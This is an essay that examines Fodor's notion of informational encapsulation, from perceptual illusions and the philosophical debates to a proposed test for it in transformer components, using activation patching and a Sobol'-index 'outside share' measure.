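# Informational encapsulation as a test for modules in neural networks

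## Modules in the mind and parts of a neural network

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two horizontal lines of the same length with short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. A viewer who measures both lines with a ruler learns that they are equal but still sees one as longer. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1985) argued from this that at least some processes of perception are insensitive to at least some of the viewer's beliefs. Wanting the illusion to go away does not remove it either, so these processes are also insensitive to some of the viewer's wishes.

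Fodor called this kind of isolation informational encapsulation. Roughly, a process is informationally encapsulated if, while it works, it can use only its own inputs and stored information, whatever other information the system contains. Fodor had human perception in mind, but we can also ask whether parts of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI systems, are encapsulated. Researchers often speak of modules in such networks, but they usually mean a group of densely connected neurons, or a part that matters for one task and not for others, rather than a module in Fodor's sense.

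The argument from the illusion concerns only one piece of knowledge and one process, at the moment of looking. Experience may well matter over longer periods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a 1966 study by Segall, Campbell and Herskovits found that Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than other adults, and that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. McCauley and Henrich took these results to show that years of visual experience can change how a person sees the lines, but granted that they do not show knowledge changing the appearance on the spot. Networks have a similar division between training, which shapes a part slowly, and the later runs in which the part operates. Extensive and varied training could shape everything a part does, and the part could still be closed to the rest of the network during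 a run.

An encapsulated process can also be complex. Fodor's example of a simple one is the blink reflex. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even if you are certain that the friend would never touch it. He argued that perception is encapsulated in the same way but is far from simple. The light reaching the eye is compatible with more than one scene, so vision has to infer what is there, using premises that the eye does not supply. Earlier psychologists had concluded too quickly that everything a person knows must be available as a premise. Jerome Bruner, for example, noted that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who know the lines are equal in length, but he considered this less important than the inference that seeing and thinking have in common. The complexity of the computation in one part of a neural network is therefore no guide to whether that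 part is encapsulated.

### Fodor's nine marks of a module

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived an old doctrine called faculty psychology, on which the mind consists of distinct mechanisms. In its familiar version the mechanisms are general, so that a single faculty of memory serves for faces, tunes and geometry alike. Fodor preferred the version of Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology, who divided the mind by subject matter. For Gall a musician's memory for music belongs to the aptitude for music, and there is no such thing as memory in general. Fodor's modules are descendants of Gall's aptitudes, and he gave them nine typical features:

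1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it going whether the person likes it or not. A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person is aware of the result and has no access to the steps that led to it.
4. Fast processing: it finishes in half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind.
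5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, at the level of "dog" or "chair" and well short of "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has circumscribed brain circuitry of its own.
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage can remove it and spare the rest, as when a patient loses the ability to recognise faces and little else.
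9. Characteristic pace and order of development: it matures on a schedule. Children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Later writers have often used the list as a checklist. Fodor himself wrote that a system is modular "to some interesting extent", and *Modularity in cognition*, a later paper on the dispute, notes that in 1983 he regarded none of the nine features as strictly necessary. But he gave encapsulation particular weight, calling it "perhaps the most important aspect of modularity" in the book and, two years later, an essential property of modular systems, one that the other features tend to accompany.

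Encapsulation ranks so high because it helps to explain several of the other marks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A system that has no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. It also has less information to search, which makes it faster, and less information to use, so its results tend to be general and take little computation. The other marks explain encapsulation less easily, since a process can be fast for many reasons.

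Researchers also disagree about how much of the mind is modular. Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that reasoning, planning and forming beliefs are not, because what a person concludes about one matter may depend on anything else they know. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that the whole mind is modular, but their criteria for a module are weaker than Fodor's. The word therefore has no agreed strict sense. It is safest to use "module" for any part of a larger system that does its own job, and to treat encapsulation as a further property that a module may or may not have.

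Encapsulation is also among the easier of the nine marks to apply to a machine. A network has no settled counterpart of conscious access and no childhood timetable of development. A standard network runs all of its parts on every input in a fixed order, so mandatory operation can't distinguish modules from other parts. Encapsulation concerns which information can affect which process, a question that applies to any system with parts.

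### What a trained network consists of

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

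*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, emphasises that people design the procedure by which a network learns but do not choose what it learns. An engineer writing an ordinary program can decide which routines may read which files. In a trained network, the engineer chooses the layout, but training determines any division of labour within it, and researchers have to discover that division afterwards.

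Most of that research concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the network keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. The stream begins as a code for the token and its position. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds something to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream at all positions before layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ for the stream after it, then

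$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula omits a rescaling step, which Barez and colleagues also omit.) The two added terms come from the layer's attention heads and its MLP block. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the original code plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes single attention heads and single MLP neurons as its basic units because each makes its own addition to the stream.

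The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary neurons. It performs the same calculation at every position and takes no account of the other positions. Attention heads do the carrying between positions. At each position a head computes three short vectors from the stream, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ and turns the results into attention weights $a_{t,t'}$, which are positive and sum to one. What it adds to the stream at position $t$ is

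$$W_O \sum_{t'} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'},$$

where $v_{t'}$ is the value at position $t'$ and $W_O$ is a table of learned weights that translates the mixture back into the format of the stream. In a model that produces text word by word, $t'$ can only be $t$ itself or an earlier position.

Suppose a network receives the input "The keys on the table", with each word as one token, and has to predict the next word, which should be "are" rather than "is". At the start, the stream at the last position encodes "table" and fifth place, but nothing about "keys". MLP blocks alone could not add that information, because they work on one position at a time. Suppose also that a head in some layer computes a query at "table" that matches the key at "keys". For illustration, it might give "keys" an attention weight of 0.8 and divide the remaining 0.2 among the other four words. The head then adds to the stream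 at "table" a vector that comes mostly from "keys". If the value at "keys" encodes that the noun is plural, the MLP block of the same layer and every later component can now use that information at the last position. The final step of the network turns the stream at that position into a probability for each possible next word, and "are" gets a higher probability than "is".

No head carries information from a later position to an earlier one, so replacing "table" with "shelf" leaves the stream at "keys" unchanged in every layer. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. A component that determines there whether the verb is singular or plural works on a stream that may also contain the topic of the conversation, the tone of the writer, and whether the keys are made of brass. The transformer's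 design does little to keep this information from the component. A single head works on a much smaller space than the full stream, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, so it may pick up only part of the information there, though training determines which part.

It is also unclear which parts of a network are candidates for modules. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers have looked beyond single neurons to directions in the space of activations, which involve many neurons at once, and to circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. In one well-known example, two attention heads work together so that the model can pick up a pattern from its input. Here, "component" can mean a neuron, a head, a block of layers, a subspace of activations or a whole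 circuit.

### Interventions on a network

Fodor had to argue from illusions and reflexes because nobody could change one signal in a viewer's visual system. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can repeat the same run as often as needed with a single number altered.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, as a lesion does in the brain. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, or to its average value, and observes what the network can no longer do. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one chosen respect, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. For this minimal pair, the experimenter would run both sentences, store the activations, and then rerun the plural sentence with one attention head's output taken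 from the singular run. If the network now prefers "is" to "are", the head's output carried the noun's number.

Each of these operations shows something about what a component does or what information it passes on. To tell whether the component is encapsulated, we also need to know what information it *cannot* use. An experiment that shows a head is important for choosing "are" does not establish this, because the same head might respond to many other facts about the text.

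To determine whether trained networks contain modules of the kind Fodor described, we need to answer three questions. How does encapsulation differ from clustering, the tendency of a network's connections to fall within groups of neurons? How can an experimenter test for encapsulation by changing inputs and patching activations? Has any part that a network acquired through training passed such a test?

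## What informational encapsulation means

Roughly, a process is informationally encapsulated if, while it runs, it can use only its own inputs and stored information. Most disagreements about encapsulation are about what "inputs" and "can" mean in this definition. If "inputs" covers anything a process ever draws on, then every process is encapsulated. If "can" means only "does", a process that merely ignores a fact on one occasion will seem unable to use it.

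### Inputs, stored information and outside information

In 1983, Fodor described informational encapsulation in terms of evidence. Perception has to choose between hypotheses about the world, and the data that can bear on the choice is generally "considerably less than the organism may know". His 2000 formulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is stricter. A system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot access information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs. It can use only what the inputs contain and what the system itself stores, for example in what Fodor called a proprietary database.

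The entry adds that information a system draws on while it works does not count as input. Suppose that a process for judging distance uses the person's belief that the object ahead is a toy car. If everything the process draws on were input, this belief would be input too, and the process would satisfy the definition, as would any other process.

A little notation makes the point plain. Let $y$ be the output of a process. Let $x$ be its dedicated inputs, the changing information that the process has the job of analysing, and let $s$ be its stored information. Everything else that the larger system contains is outside information, $z$. The output may depend on all of these, so $y = f(x, s, z)$. The process is encapsulated if, with $x$ and $s$ held fixed, no change in the outside information can change the output:

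$$f(x, s, z) = f(x, s, z') \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every pair } z, z'.$$

If we relabel the pair $(x, z)$ as the input, nothing remains outside it, and every $f$ meets the condition. The requirement can therefore exclude some processes only if we define the dedicated inputs by something other than the fact that the process uses them.

Fodor's model case is the parser, the mechanism that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a person hears it. A parser contains a grammar of its language. In a 1984 passage that the entry quotes, Fodor described the parser as inferring from the sound of an utterance what type of sentence the speaker meant to produce. Its premises can include what the ear supplies about the sound and what the grammar contains about the language's sentence types, "and nothing else". The sound is the dedicated input, the grammar is stored information,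 and whatever the listener knows about the speaker, the topic or the world is outside information. The parser uses the grammar in every analysis, but the grammar is not an input, because analysing it is not the parser's job.

Fodor used the sentence "They are flying planes" to show that a grammar can allow two structures for the same words. The sentence can mean that some people are piloting planes or that some objects are planes in flight. A listener beside a runway might hear it while watching two pilots climb into their cockpits. An encapsulated parser could deliver both structures, or prefer one because of a rule in the grammar, but it could not use the sight of the pilots to prefer the first. A later process with access to what the listener sees would have to make that choice.

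Experiments on speech are some evidence against this picture. Richard Warren (1970) replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, and listeners heard the word as if the sound were there. This result is consistent with Fodor's view, because only one English word fits the gap and the parser's own store could include a list of English words. Warren and Warren (1970) used a fragment that several words fit, a missing sound followed by "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence ended "is on the axle" and "peel" when it ended "is on the orange". No rule of grammar connects wheels with axles, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the result suggests that speech perception is sensitive to context. A defender of Fodor could reply that the language system itself stores such associations between words, but a defender who keeps adding to the store in this way will end up with a claim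 that no experiment could refute.

Stored information does not have to take the form of sentences. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, reads Fodor's innate modules as having a certain built-in structure and warns against thinking of their content as a theory. Fodor had made a similar point about memory. People can repeat back only about seven unrelated items after a single hearing. This limit, if there is one, comes from how the mechanism is built. Fodor doubted that anybody would seriously suggest that people tacitly follow a rule to learn the first seven items and forget the rest. A process may likewise embody an assumption about the world that is not explicitly represented in any part of it.

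Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, described roughly what follows for perception. Two creatures with the same perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things when given the same stimulation, however much their theories of the world differ. This applies the condition above to a pair of observers. If $x$ and $s$ are the same for both but $z$ differs, $y$ should be the same.

### Encapsulation from a particular system

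Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, treats encapsulation as a relation between two systems. System A is encapsulated from system B insofar as A can access only its own database and that database excludes the information accessible to B. On this definition, a visual process might be encapsulated from a person's beliefs but open to information from hearing. Encapsulation can also come in degrees, because A's database may contain more or less of the information accessible to B. Clarke sets the degrees aside and calls a perceptual system encapsulated from cognition only if its database contains no cognitive information.

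The relational version needs careful reading when two systems contain the same information. People judge a surface's shape from its shading by assuming where the light comes from. The visual system may store the assumption that light comes from above, and the person may also believe it. Taken literally, Clarke's wording would make vision less encapsulated from belief simply because the two agree. Encapsulation should depend instead on which copy the visual system uses. Suppose the person learns that all the light in a certain room comes from the floor. If the shapes in the room look the same as before, vision is relying on its own copy, and the overlap with belief does not make it less encapsulated.

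Clarke also says more than Fodor did about the difference between inputs and database. Inputs are the constantly changing states that a module has the function of analysing, and they typically come from the sense organs. The database is the fixed body of information that guides the analysis. This distinction involves two contrasts, one between what changes and what stays fixed, and one between what a module analyses and what it uses for the analysis. The two usually coincide, but not always. For example, a belief formed a minute ago is a new and changing state, but a visual process that used it to interpret the light would be using it as a premise rather than analysing it, and encapsulation forbids that.

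People who accept all these definitions may still disagree about whether vision is encapsulated, because they disagree about where the visual module begins. *Revisiting the empirical case against perceptual modularity* (Masrour, Nirshberg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two versions of the claim. On primary encapsulation, the module begins at the sensory receptors, such as those in the retina. On middle encapsulation, it begins later, after the parts that only convert light into nerve signals and pass them on. Suppose attending to the left side of a scene strengthens the signals from that side at a relay between the eye and the visual part of the brain. Attention has then affected processing inside the module if the module begins at the retina, but has changed only the module's input if it begins after the relay.

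Both versions allow people to affect what they see by choosing where to look. An experienced birdwatcher may identify a bird faster than a novice only because she directs her eyes better, which gives her visual module more useful input. According to Masrour and colleagues, middle encapsulation is the more popular version among defenders of modules. It is also harder to refute, because an experimenter has to rule out the effects of attention on the relays as well as eye movements.

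Masrour and colleagues also doubt that it means much to say that *some* part of the perceptual system is encapsulated, since a small group of neurons, or even one neuron, might qualify. They therefore add requirements for a module's output. One is that the output must be ready for use in thought and action without further processing. Another, which their paper targets, is that the output must be available for such things as verbal report and deliberate action. They argue that findings from neuroscience count against any visual module that is encapsulated and also meets this second requirement. Whether or not they are right about vision, it matters what an encapsulated part does, because a neuron that responds only to three neighbours tells us little about how a mind is organised.

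### Related properties

**Cognitive impenetrability.** Zenon Pylyshyn called a system cognitively impenetrable if, roughly, the person's beliefs, goals and other central states do not directly influence its operations. Some authors use this term interchangeably with Fodor's "informational encapsulation". *Challenges to the Modularity Thesis Under the Bayesian Brain Models* (George and Sunny, 2019), for example, uses "cognitive impenetrability" to mean a restriction on information from any other module. But encapsulation excludes other outside information as well as beliefs and goals, so on the usual view it implies cognitive impenetrability but is not implied by it.

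The McGurk effect illustrates the difference between encapsulation and cognitive impenetrability. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". The effect is consistent with speech perception being cognitively impenetrable, because lip movements are not beliefs. But it does seem to show that speech perception uses visual information, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz has cited it as evidence against encapsulation.

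Defenders reply that speech perception has the job of analysing lips as well as sounds. As Clarke points out, Fodor took it to work on the outputs of both visual and auditory modules. This reply reclassifies lip movements from outside information to dedicated inputs, a kind of relabelling that can make encapsulation trivial. There is some independent reason for it here, because the lips and the sound both carry information about the same syllable, so a system that identifies syllables might well analyse both. Other cases offer no such reason. For example, people who see one flash while they hear two beeps often report two flashes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible candidate for a single specialised system that would take both as its inputs. The double flash is therefore better evidence against encapsulation than the McGurk effect.

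**Limited central access.** This mark of a module concerns the flow of information out of a system, whereas encapsulation concerns the flow in. A system could have either one without the other. If the language system could draw on everything the listener knew, the steps it takes to analyse a sentence could still be hidden from the listener, and the system could still be encapsulated if the listener were able to follow those steps but its access to the listener's knowledge remained limited.

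**Domain specificity.** A system is domain specific if it answers only a narrow range of questions, whereas encapsulation limits the information it can use to answer them. *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (Butterfill, 2007) discusses an experiment by Ken Cheng (1986) that illustrates both properties. Cheng reported that a disoriented rat uses only the geometry of its surroundings to work out where it is. If the geometry fits two places equally well, the rat cannot use other features to decide between them, even though it uses such features for other purposes. Cheng proposed that rats have a module for location that uses only geometric information. Other researchers have since challenged Cheng's findings, but the findings still illustrate how encapsulation would appear in behaviour, with one of the animal's systems unable to use relevant information that the animal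 has.

A system with a narrow job may have no restriction on the information it can use. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) gives the example of identifying threats, which probably involves motion detection, memory and emotional processing.

**Change through learning.** An encapsulated module may store information that originally came from outside it. Masrour and colleagues hold that a process accesses a content only if the content figures in the *immediate* explanation of what the process does. In their example, John believes that Steve is human and infers that Steve is mortal. The immediate explanation includes his belief that all humans are mortal. He may have learned this from a book, which he may have read because he believed that books are useful. The inference does not access his belief about books, which is only part of its history. By the same reasoning, an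 adult's parser does not access the conversations from which the adult learned the grammar as a child.

Masrour and colleagues nevertheless rule out some learning. They accept additive learning, which gives a module new capacities, such as recognising printed words. But revisionary learning, which changes the parameters of existing capacities, violates encapsulation on their definition if it results from access to information outside the module. This restriction does not fit well with their account of access. Once the parameters have changed, the outside information is part of the module's history, just as the usefulness of books is part of John's history. It seems more consistent to count revision as a violation only if it happens while the module is processing the input in question, and to allow any learning between occasions. This matters for neural networks because training them consists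 largely of revising parameters.

### What a system cannot use and what it does not use

Peter Carruthers distinguished two strengths of encapsulation. A system is narrow-scope encapsulated, as Fodor required, if it can use no outside information during its processing. A system is wide-scope encapsulated if there is at least some outside information that it cannot use. For example, if a mind contains a thousand items of information outside a system, the system could use 999 of them and still be wide-scope encapsulated.

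Almost any real system will pass the wide-scope requirement. Prinz objected that such systems are unencapsulated in Fodor's sense, and the encyclopedia entry agrees that Carruthers's use of the word is somewhat misleading. But Fodor's 1983 phrase also suggests the wide-scope requirement. If perception can use "considerably less" than the organism knows, it cannot use everything, but it may still use some outside information. The narrow-scope requirement comes from the words "nothing else" in the parser example and from the 2000 definition.

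Carruthers wanted the weaker requirement because a mental process has to be tractable, meaning that a person can complete it with the time and energy available. He argued that a process can be tractable only if some information is inaccessible to it, since otherwise it would have too much to search. He concluded that the mind must consist of wide-scope encapsulated systems. Richard Samuels replied that a process can be tractable even if it is able to reach any of the information, as long as it doesn't in fact search all of it. Similarly, a reader who may take down any book in a large library can still finish her essay by the evening if she has a good way of choosing the few she opens.

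Samuels's point weakens the argument that fast processes must be encapsulated, and it also makes encapsulation harder to establish by observation. Observing that a process did not use a piece of information on some occasion does not show that it could not use it, as encapsulation requires. For example, George and Sunny report that Prinz accepts that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists, but holds that perception overrides belief when the two conflict and that belief can affect what we see when they do not. On this account, the visual process has access to the belief all along. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested another explanation to Clarke, that beliefs may act on perception too slowly to make a difference.

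An experimenter can't tell these explanations apart from a persistent illusion alone. They would need to show that belief still has no effect when it doesn't conflict with the stimulus, or when it has had ample time to act. Each such result rules out one reason why an accessible belief might have gone unused. Unless we can inspect how a system is built, we therefore always have to infer that it *cannot* use some information partly from the range of conditions in which it did not.

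### Clarke's argument that beliefs can act between modules

Most participants in the debate assume that if beliefs affect perception, then perceptual systems are not encapsulated, but Clarke denies this. Philosophers call the effects at issue cognitive penetration, and an effect has to meet two conditions to count. First, it must be direct, meaning that every step from the belief to the change in perception is psychological and takes place inside the person. Turning one's head to get a better view does not qualify. Second, the effect must make sense given what the belief is about. A fear of failing an exam might bring on a migraine that makes a person see flashing lights, but this fails the second condition because the lights have nothing to do with the content of the fear. A better candidate is someone who sees an orange heart as redder than it is because they believe that hearts are usually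 red.

Clarke then argues as follows:

1. A module is encapsulated from cognition if it interprets its inputs on the basis of its own fixed database alone, and the database contains no cognitive information.
2. A sense such as vision need not be a single module. It may consist of a hierarchy of modules, in which the outputs of some are the inputs of others. Fodor himself said that one module for each sense was never his intended doctrine.
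3. A belief or intention might alter or supplement a representation after one module has produced it and before the next has begun to work on it.
4. This would change the inputs of the later module and leave its database as it was.
5. The process that makes the alteration may itself be a piece of thinking, and so not one of the computations of perception.
6. Beliefs could therefore have a direct and meaningful effect on perception while every perceptual module, and every perceptual computation, remained encapsulated.

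In the earlier notation, cognition changes the later module's input $x$, but the module's output $y$ for that new $x$ does not depend on what else the person believes.

The fifth step answers the objection that an operation combining a belief with a visual representation must itself have access to beliefs, and so looks like an unencapsulated step in perception. Clarke's example is deliberately forming a mental image. People ordinarily regard this as a kind of imaginative thinking, and he sees no reason to classify it as perception just because the result ends up among visual representations.

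Mental images are also his main evidence that minds work this way. Brockmole and colleagues (2002) showed people two sets of 12 dots, one after the other. Together the sets filled all but one place in a five-by-five grid, and the task was to find the empty place. With up to 50 milliseconds between the sets, vision merges them and the task is easy. With 100 milliseconds, people do badly because they have to rely on working memory and retain only about four dots from the first set. But when the gap was between 1.5 and 5 seconds, and the experimenters asked people to imagine the first set as still present, they did almost as well as if they had seen all 24 dots at once. Forming a mental image takes about 1.5 seconds, according to independent estimates.

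In another experiment, Pearson and colleagues (2008) showed each eye a different pattern, which normally makes people see one pattern for a while and then the other. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand made it more likely to dominate, and so did showing it faintly beforehand. Clarke infers that a mental image enters visual processing in the same place and in the same way as a weak signal from the eyes, and is therefore an input. Some psychologists already believe there is a "visual buffer" that holds the results of earlier visual processes for later ones to use, and images could enter there. Clarke suggests that encapsulation would explain why they enter only there, since modules with closed databases can be influenced only through their inputs.

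I'd call this suggestive.

The inference relies on imagined and faint patterns having the same effect in one respect, and Clarke offers it only until someone finds a better explanation.

Clarke's argument depends on counting a mental image as an input to a module, which not every definition of encapsulation allows. He counts it as an input because the module analyses it like any other. Masrour and colleagues allow a module to use only its own contents and what it receives from *earlier* units in the perceptual hierarchy. A mental image comes from cognition, so on their definition it seems to count as outside information even if it arrives where inputs normally arrive. The two definitions agree about most other cases.

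Critics may complain that Clarke has made encapsulation too easy to satisfy, because whenever an experiment shows that a belief affects perception, a defender can say that the belief acted on an input between two modules. Clarke considers the related charge that he has changed the subject, and replies that his version preserves most of what made encapsulation interesting. Each perceptual module still works from a restricted store of information, while ordinary reasoning, as Fodor saw it, can draw on anything a person knows. The modules also remain tractable because each has little to search.

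He concedes that the consequences for knowledge are less clear. If beliefs can shape the inputs to perception, then perception may seem to confirm a belief that helped to produce it. But Fodor had always accepted that people can influence their inputs by looking away or shifting their attention.

Clarke also names findings that would count against his thesis. One is evidence that beliefs affect perception at arbitrary points, where no one has independent grounds for placing a boundary between modules. Another is a perceptual computation that relies on access to beliefs or other central states. These conditions give the thesis some content, provided researchers identify the boundaries first. The complaint is justified if defenders may add a new boundary wherever they find an effect of belief.

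### Whether a module has to be encapsulated

Fodor insisted on encapsulation partly for reasons of scientific method. He wrote that successful science needs fairly simple subsystems that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ". An encapsulated parser is such a subsystem. A researcher can study it by supplying the right sounds, without reproducing the listener's opinions, memories and plans, because these don't affect its output. If a system can draw on everything a person knows, we may learn little about its behaviour elsewhere by studying it in the laboratory.

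Carruthers cannot require encapsulation of all modules, because he believes that the systems for reasoning and planning are modular and accepts that they use outside information. For him, a module is an isolable system with a particular function. His main requirements are that damage can impair one module and spare the others, and that the rest of the mind has no access to a module's internal workings. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban require only that a module be a functionally specialised mechanism. Ilie and Jaeggi follow them in treating specialisation as central and encapsulation as a matter of degree.

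Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron argue that without narrow-scope encapsulation, modularity does less to explain why damage can remove one ability and leave others intact. If one system relies on information from another, damage to the second may also impair the first.

Prinz instead disagrees with Fodor about the facts. He argues that the systems for perception and language rarely have the features on Fodor's list, encapsulation included, so that at most there are "scattered islands of modularity". Experiments could in principle show that Prinz is wrong about speech or vision, but they couldn't show that Barrett and Kurzban are wrong to call an unencapsulated mechanism a module, because that depends on how "module" is defined.

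David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz (2022) think much of the dispute is a confusion of this sort. In their view, people who find modules everywhere are describing what mechanisms do, while people who deny that modules are everywhere are asking which parts of the mind operate outside the control of a central agent. Jonathan Egeland (2024) replied that the two sides are closer than this suggests. Most defenders of a thoroughly modular mind also require domain specificity, and some of their opponents care more about domain specificity than about encapsulation.

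Butterfill objects to defining modules as encapsulated processes. If that were all "module" meant, saying that lost rats ignore useful features because they rely on a module would do little more than label the finding. For modules to explain such limits, they must have some further property that results in their encapsulation. He proposes that modular thinking involves a special kind of computation that is insensitive to the shifting relations between a person's beliefs.

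Fodor's point about isolation holds whatever we call the parts. A specialised mechanism that relies on outside information may behave quite differently when a researcher removes it from its surroundings or puts it into new ones, while an encapsulated one will still give the same output for the same dedicated inputs. Even then, if Clarke is right about what can happen between modules, predicting what the whole system will do also requires finding out what changes those inputs before they reach the module.

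## What encapsulation would mean inside a neural network

A network component's stored information is fairly easy to identify. It is mostly the component's own weights, which stay the same from run to run. Its dedicated inputs are harder to identify, because nearly every component of a transformer reads from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have added to.

If a component's inputs are defined as all the activations it reads, the component is a fixed function of its inputs, since the same activations always produce the same output. Every neuron, head and block then counts as encapsulated, even a neuron that responds to everything in the text.

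If we instead count only the part of the text that the component is about, almost nothing is encapsulated. In "The keys on the table", a component that helps to choose between "is" and "are" is about the number of the first noun. But if we replace "table" with "shelf", or put a sentence about the weather in front, the stream at the last position changes, and the component's output will usually change a little too. Single neurons in most transformers also respond to combinations of features, as *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) points out, so a component that reads a neuron for one fact tends to pick up others with it.

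### A working definition

A useful test has to lie between these two readings, and the experimenter has to declare its terms beforehand. These are the component and its output $c$, a class of inputs to the network, the dedicated inputs $D$ and the outside information $O$. The component is encapsulated from $O$ on that class if $c$ does not change when $O$ changes and $D$ stays fixed:

$$c(D, O) = c(D, O') \quad \text{for every } D \text{ and every pair } O, O' \text{ in the class.}$$

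Here $D$ and $O$ are facts about the text, and $c$ is an activation inside the network. For the choice of verb, the class might be all phrases of the form "The [noun] on the [noun]". $D$ could be the number of the first noun, and $O$ everything else about the two nouns. A neuron passes if its activation at the last position is the same for every phrase with a plural first noun, such as "The keys on the table" and "The dogs on the shelves".

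Passing the test shows encapsulation only for the $O$ and the class that the experimenter named. For example, a neuron might be encapsulated from the identity of the nouns and still respond to the language of the text.

The experimenter has to fix $D$ in advance, for a reason that does not depend on the result. Otherwise, if the neuron turned out to respond to the second noun's number, anyone who wanted it to pass could relabel that number as a dedicated input. Here the reason is grammatical, since the verb should agree with "keys" regardless of the second noun.

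The way a component is chosen can also make it more likely to pass the test. Saha and colleagues argue that the parts of a network can be subspaces of its activations, revealed by a suitable rotation of the axes, rather than sets of neurons. To find such subspaces in image models, they used groups of pictures with the same content in different artistic styles, or the same style with different content. They trained a transformation to place pictures with the same content close together in one subspace, and pictures with the same style close together in another. The search for a content subspace therefore favours directions that are insensitive to style. If the subspace then passes our test on new pictures, this shows that the layer encodes content in a way that can be separated from style, but the earlier layers may still have used style at every step in producing that encoding.

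### Outside share

Few components will meet the condition exactly, so we also need to measure how far a component falls short of it. A natural candidate is the outside share, the fraction of the variance of $c$ that remains when $D$ is fixed:

$$\text{outside share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid D)]}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(c \mid D)$ is the variance of the output $c$ when $D$ is fixed and only $O$ varies. The numerator averages this variance over the values of $D$, and the denominator is the variance of $c$ when both vary. The experimenter must vary $O$ and $D$ so that they are statistically independent. If $c$ is a vector, we can sum the variances of its entries in the numerator and the denominator.

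The formula comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a mathematical model contributes to the spread of its results. Ilya Sobol' introduced a family of such measures in a 1990 Russian paper, published in English in 1993. The one used here is the total-effect index, or total Sobol' index, of $O$. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, credit it to Homma and Saltelli (1996) and give the form for any group of inputs. Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, used the grouped form to measure how much a doubtful assumption affects predictions of how a contaminant moves through porous ground. A precedent closer to encapsulation is *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which applied Sobol' indices to the fairness of algorithms. Using the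 total index to measure encapsulation is a proposal, not an established method.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, proved that the index also equals the relative squared error of the best approximation that leaves the group out. An outside share of 0.1 therefore means that the best prediction from $D$ alone explains 90% of the variance of the component's output.

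Take a component whose output is

$$c = 3d + o,$$

where $d$ is the dedicated input, $o$ is outside information, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the other. The variance of $3d$ is 9 and the variance of $o$ is 1, so the variance of $c$ is 10. With $d$ fixed, only $o$ varies, and the variance is 1. The outside share is $1/10$. In terms of size the influence is larger than this may suggest, since flipping $o$ moves the output by 2 and flipping $d$ moves it by 6.

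Now suppose that $o$ always equals $d$ in the data. The output is then always $4d$. Once $d$ is fixed, nothing is left to vary, and the outside share is 0, although the component reads $o$ exactly as before. Weaker correlations have a weaker effect of the same kind. If the correlation between $d$ and $o$ is $\rho$, the measured share is

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{10+6\rho},$$

which is about 0.058 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.012 for 0.9. Portone and colleagues note that correlations typically make total indices smaller, because one group of inputs carries some of the information in the other. Ordinary text is full of such correlations, which is why the experimenter has to break them before measuring.

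Correlations within the outside information can also mislead. Hart and Gremaud describe a case in which two variables each have a small index but the pair has a large one, because either variable can stand in for the other. For example, the topic of a news report is usually apparent from both its headline and its vocabulary. If an experimenter starts with reports in which the two agree and varies only one at a time, they may find almost no effect from either. To test for encapsulation from the topic, the experimenter has to vary both together.

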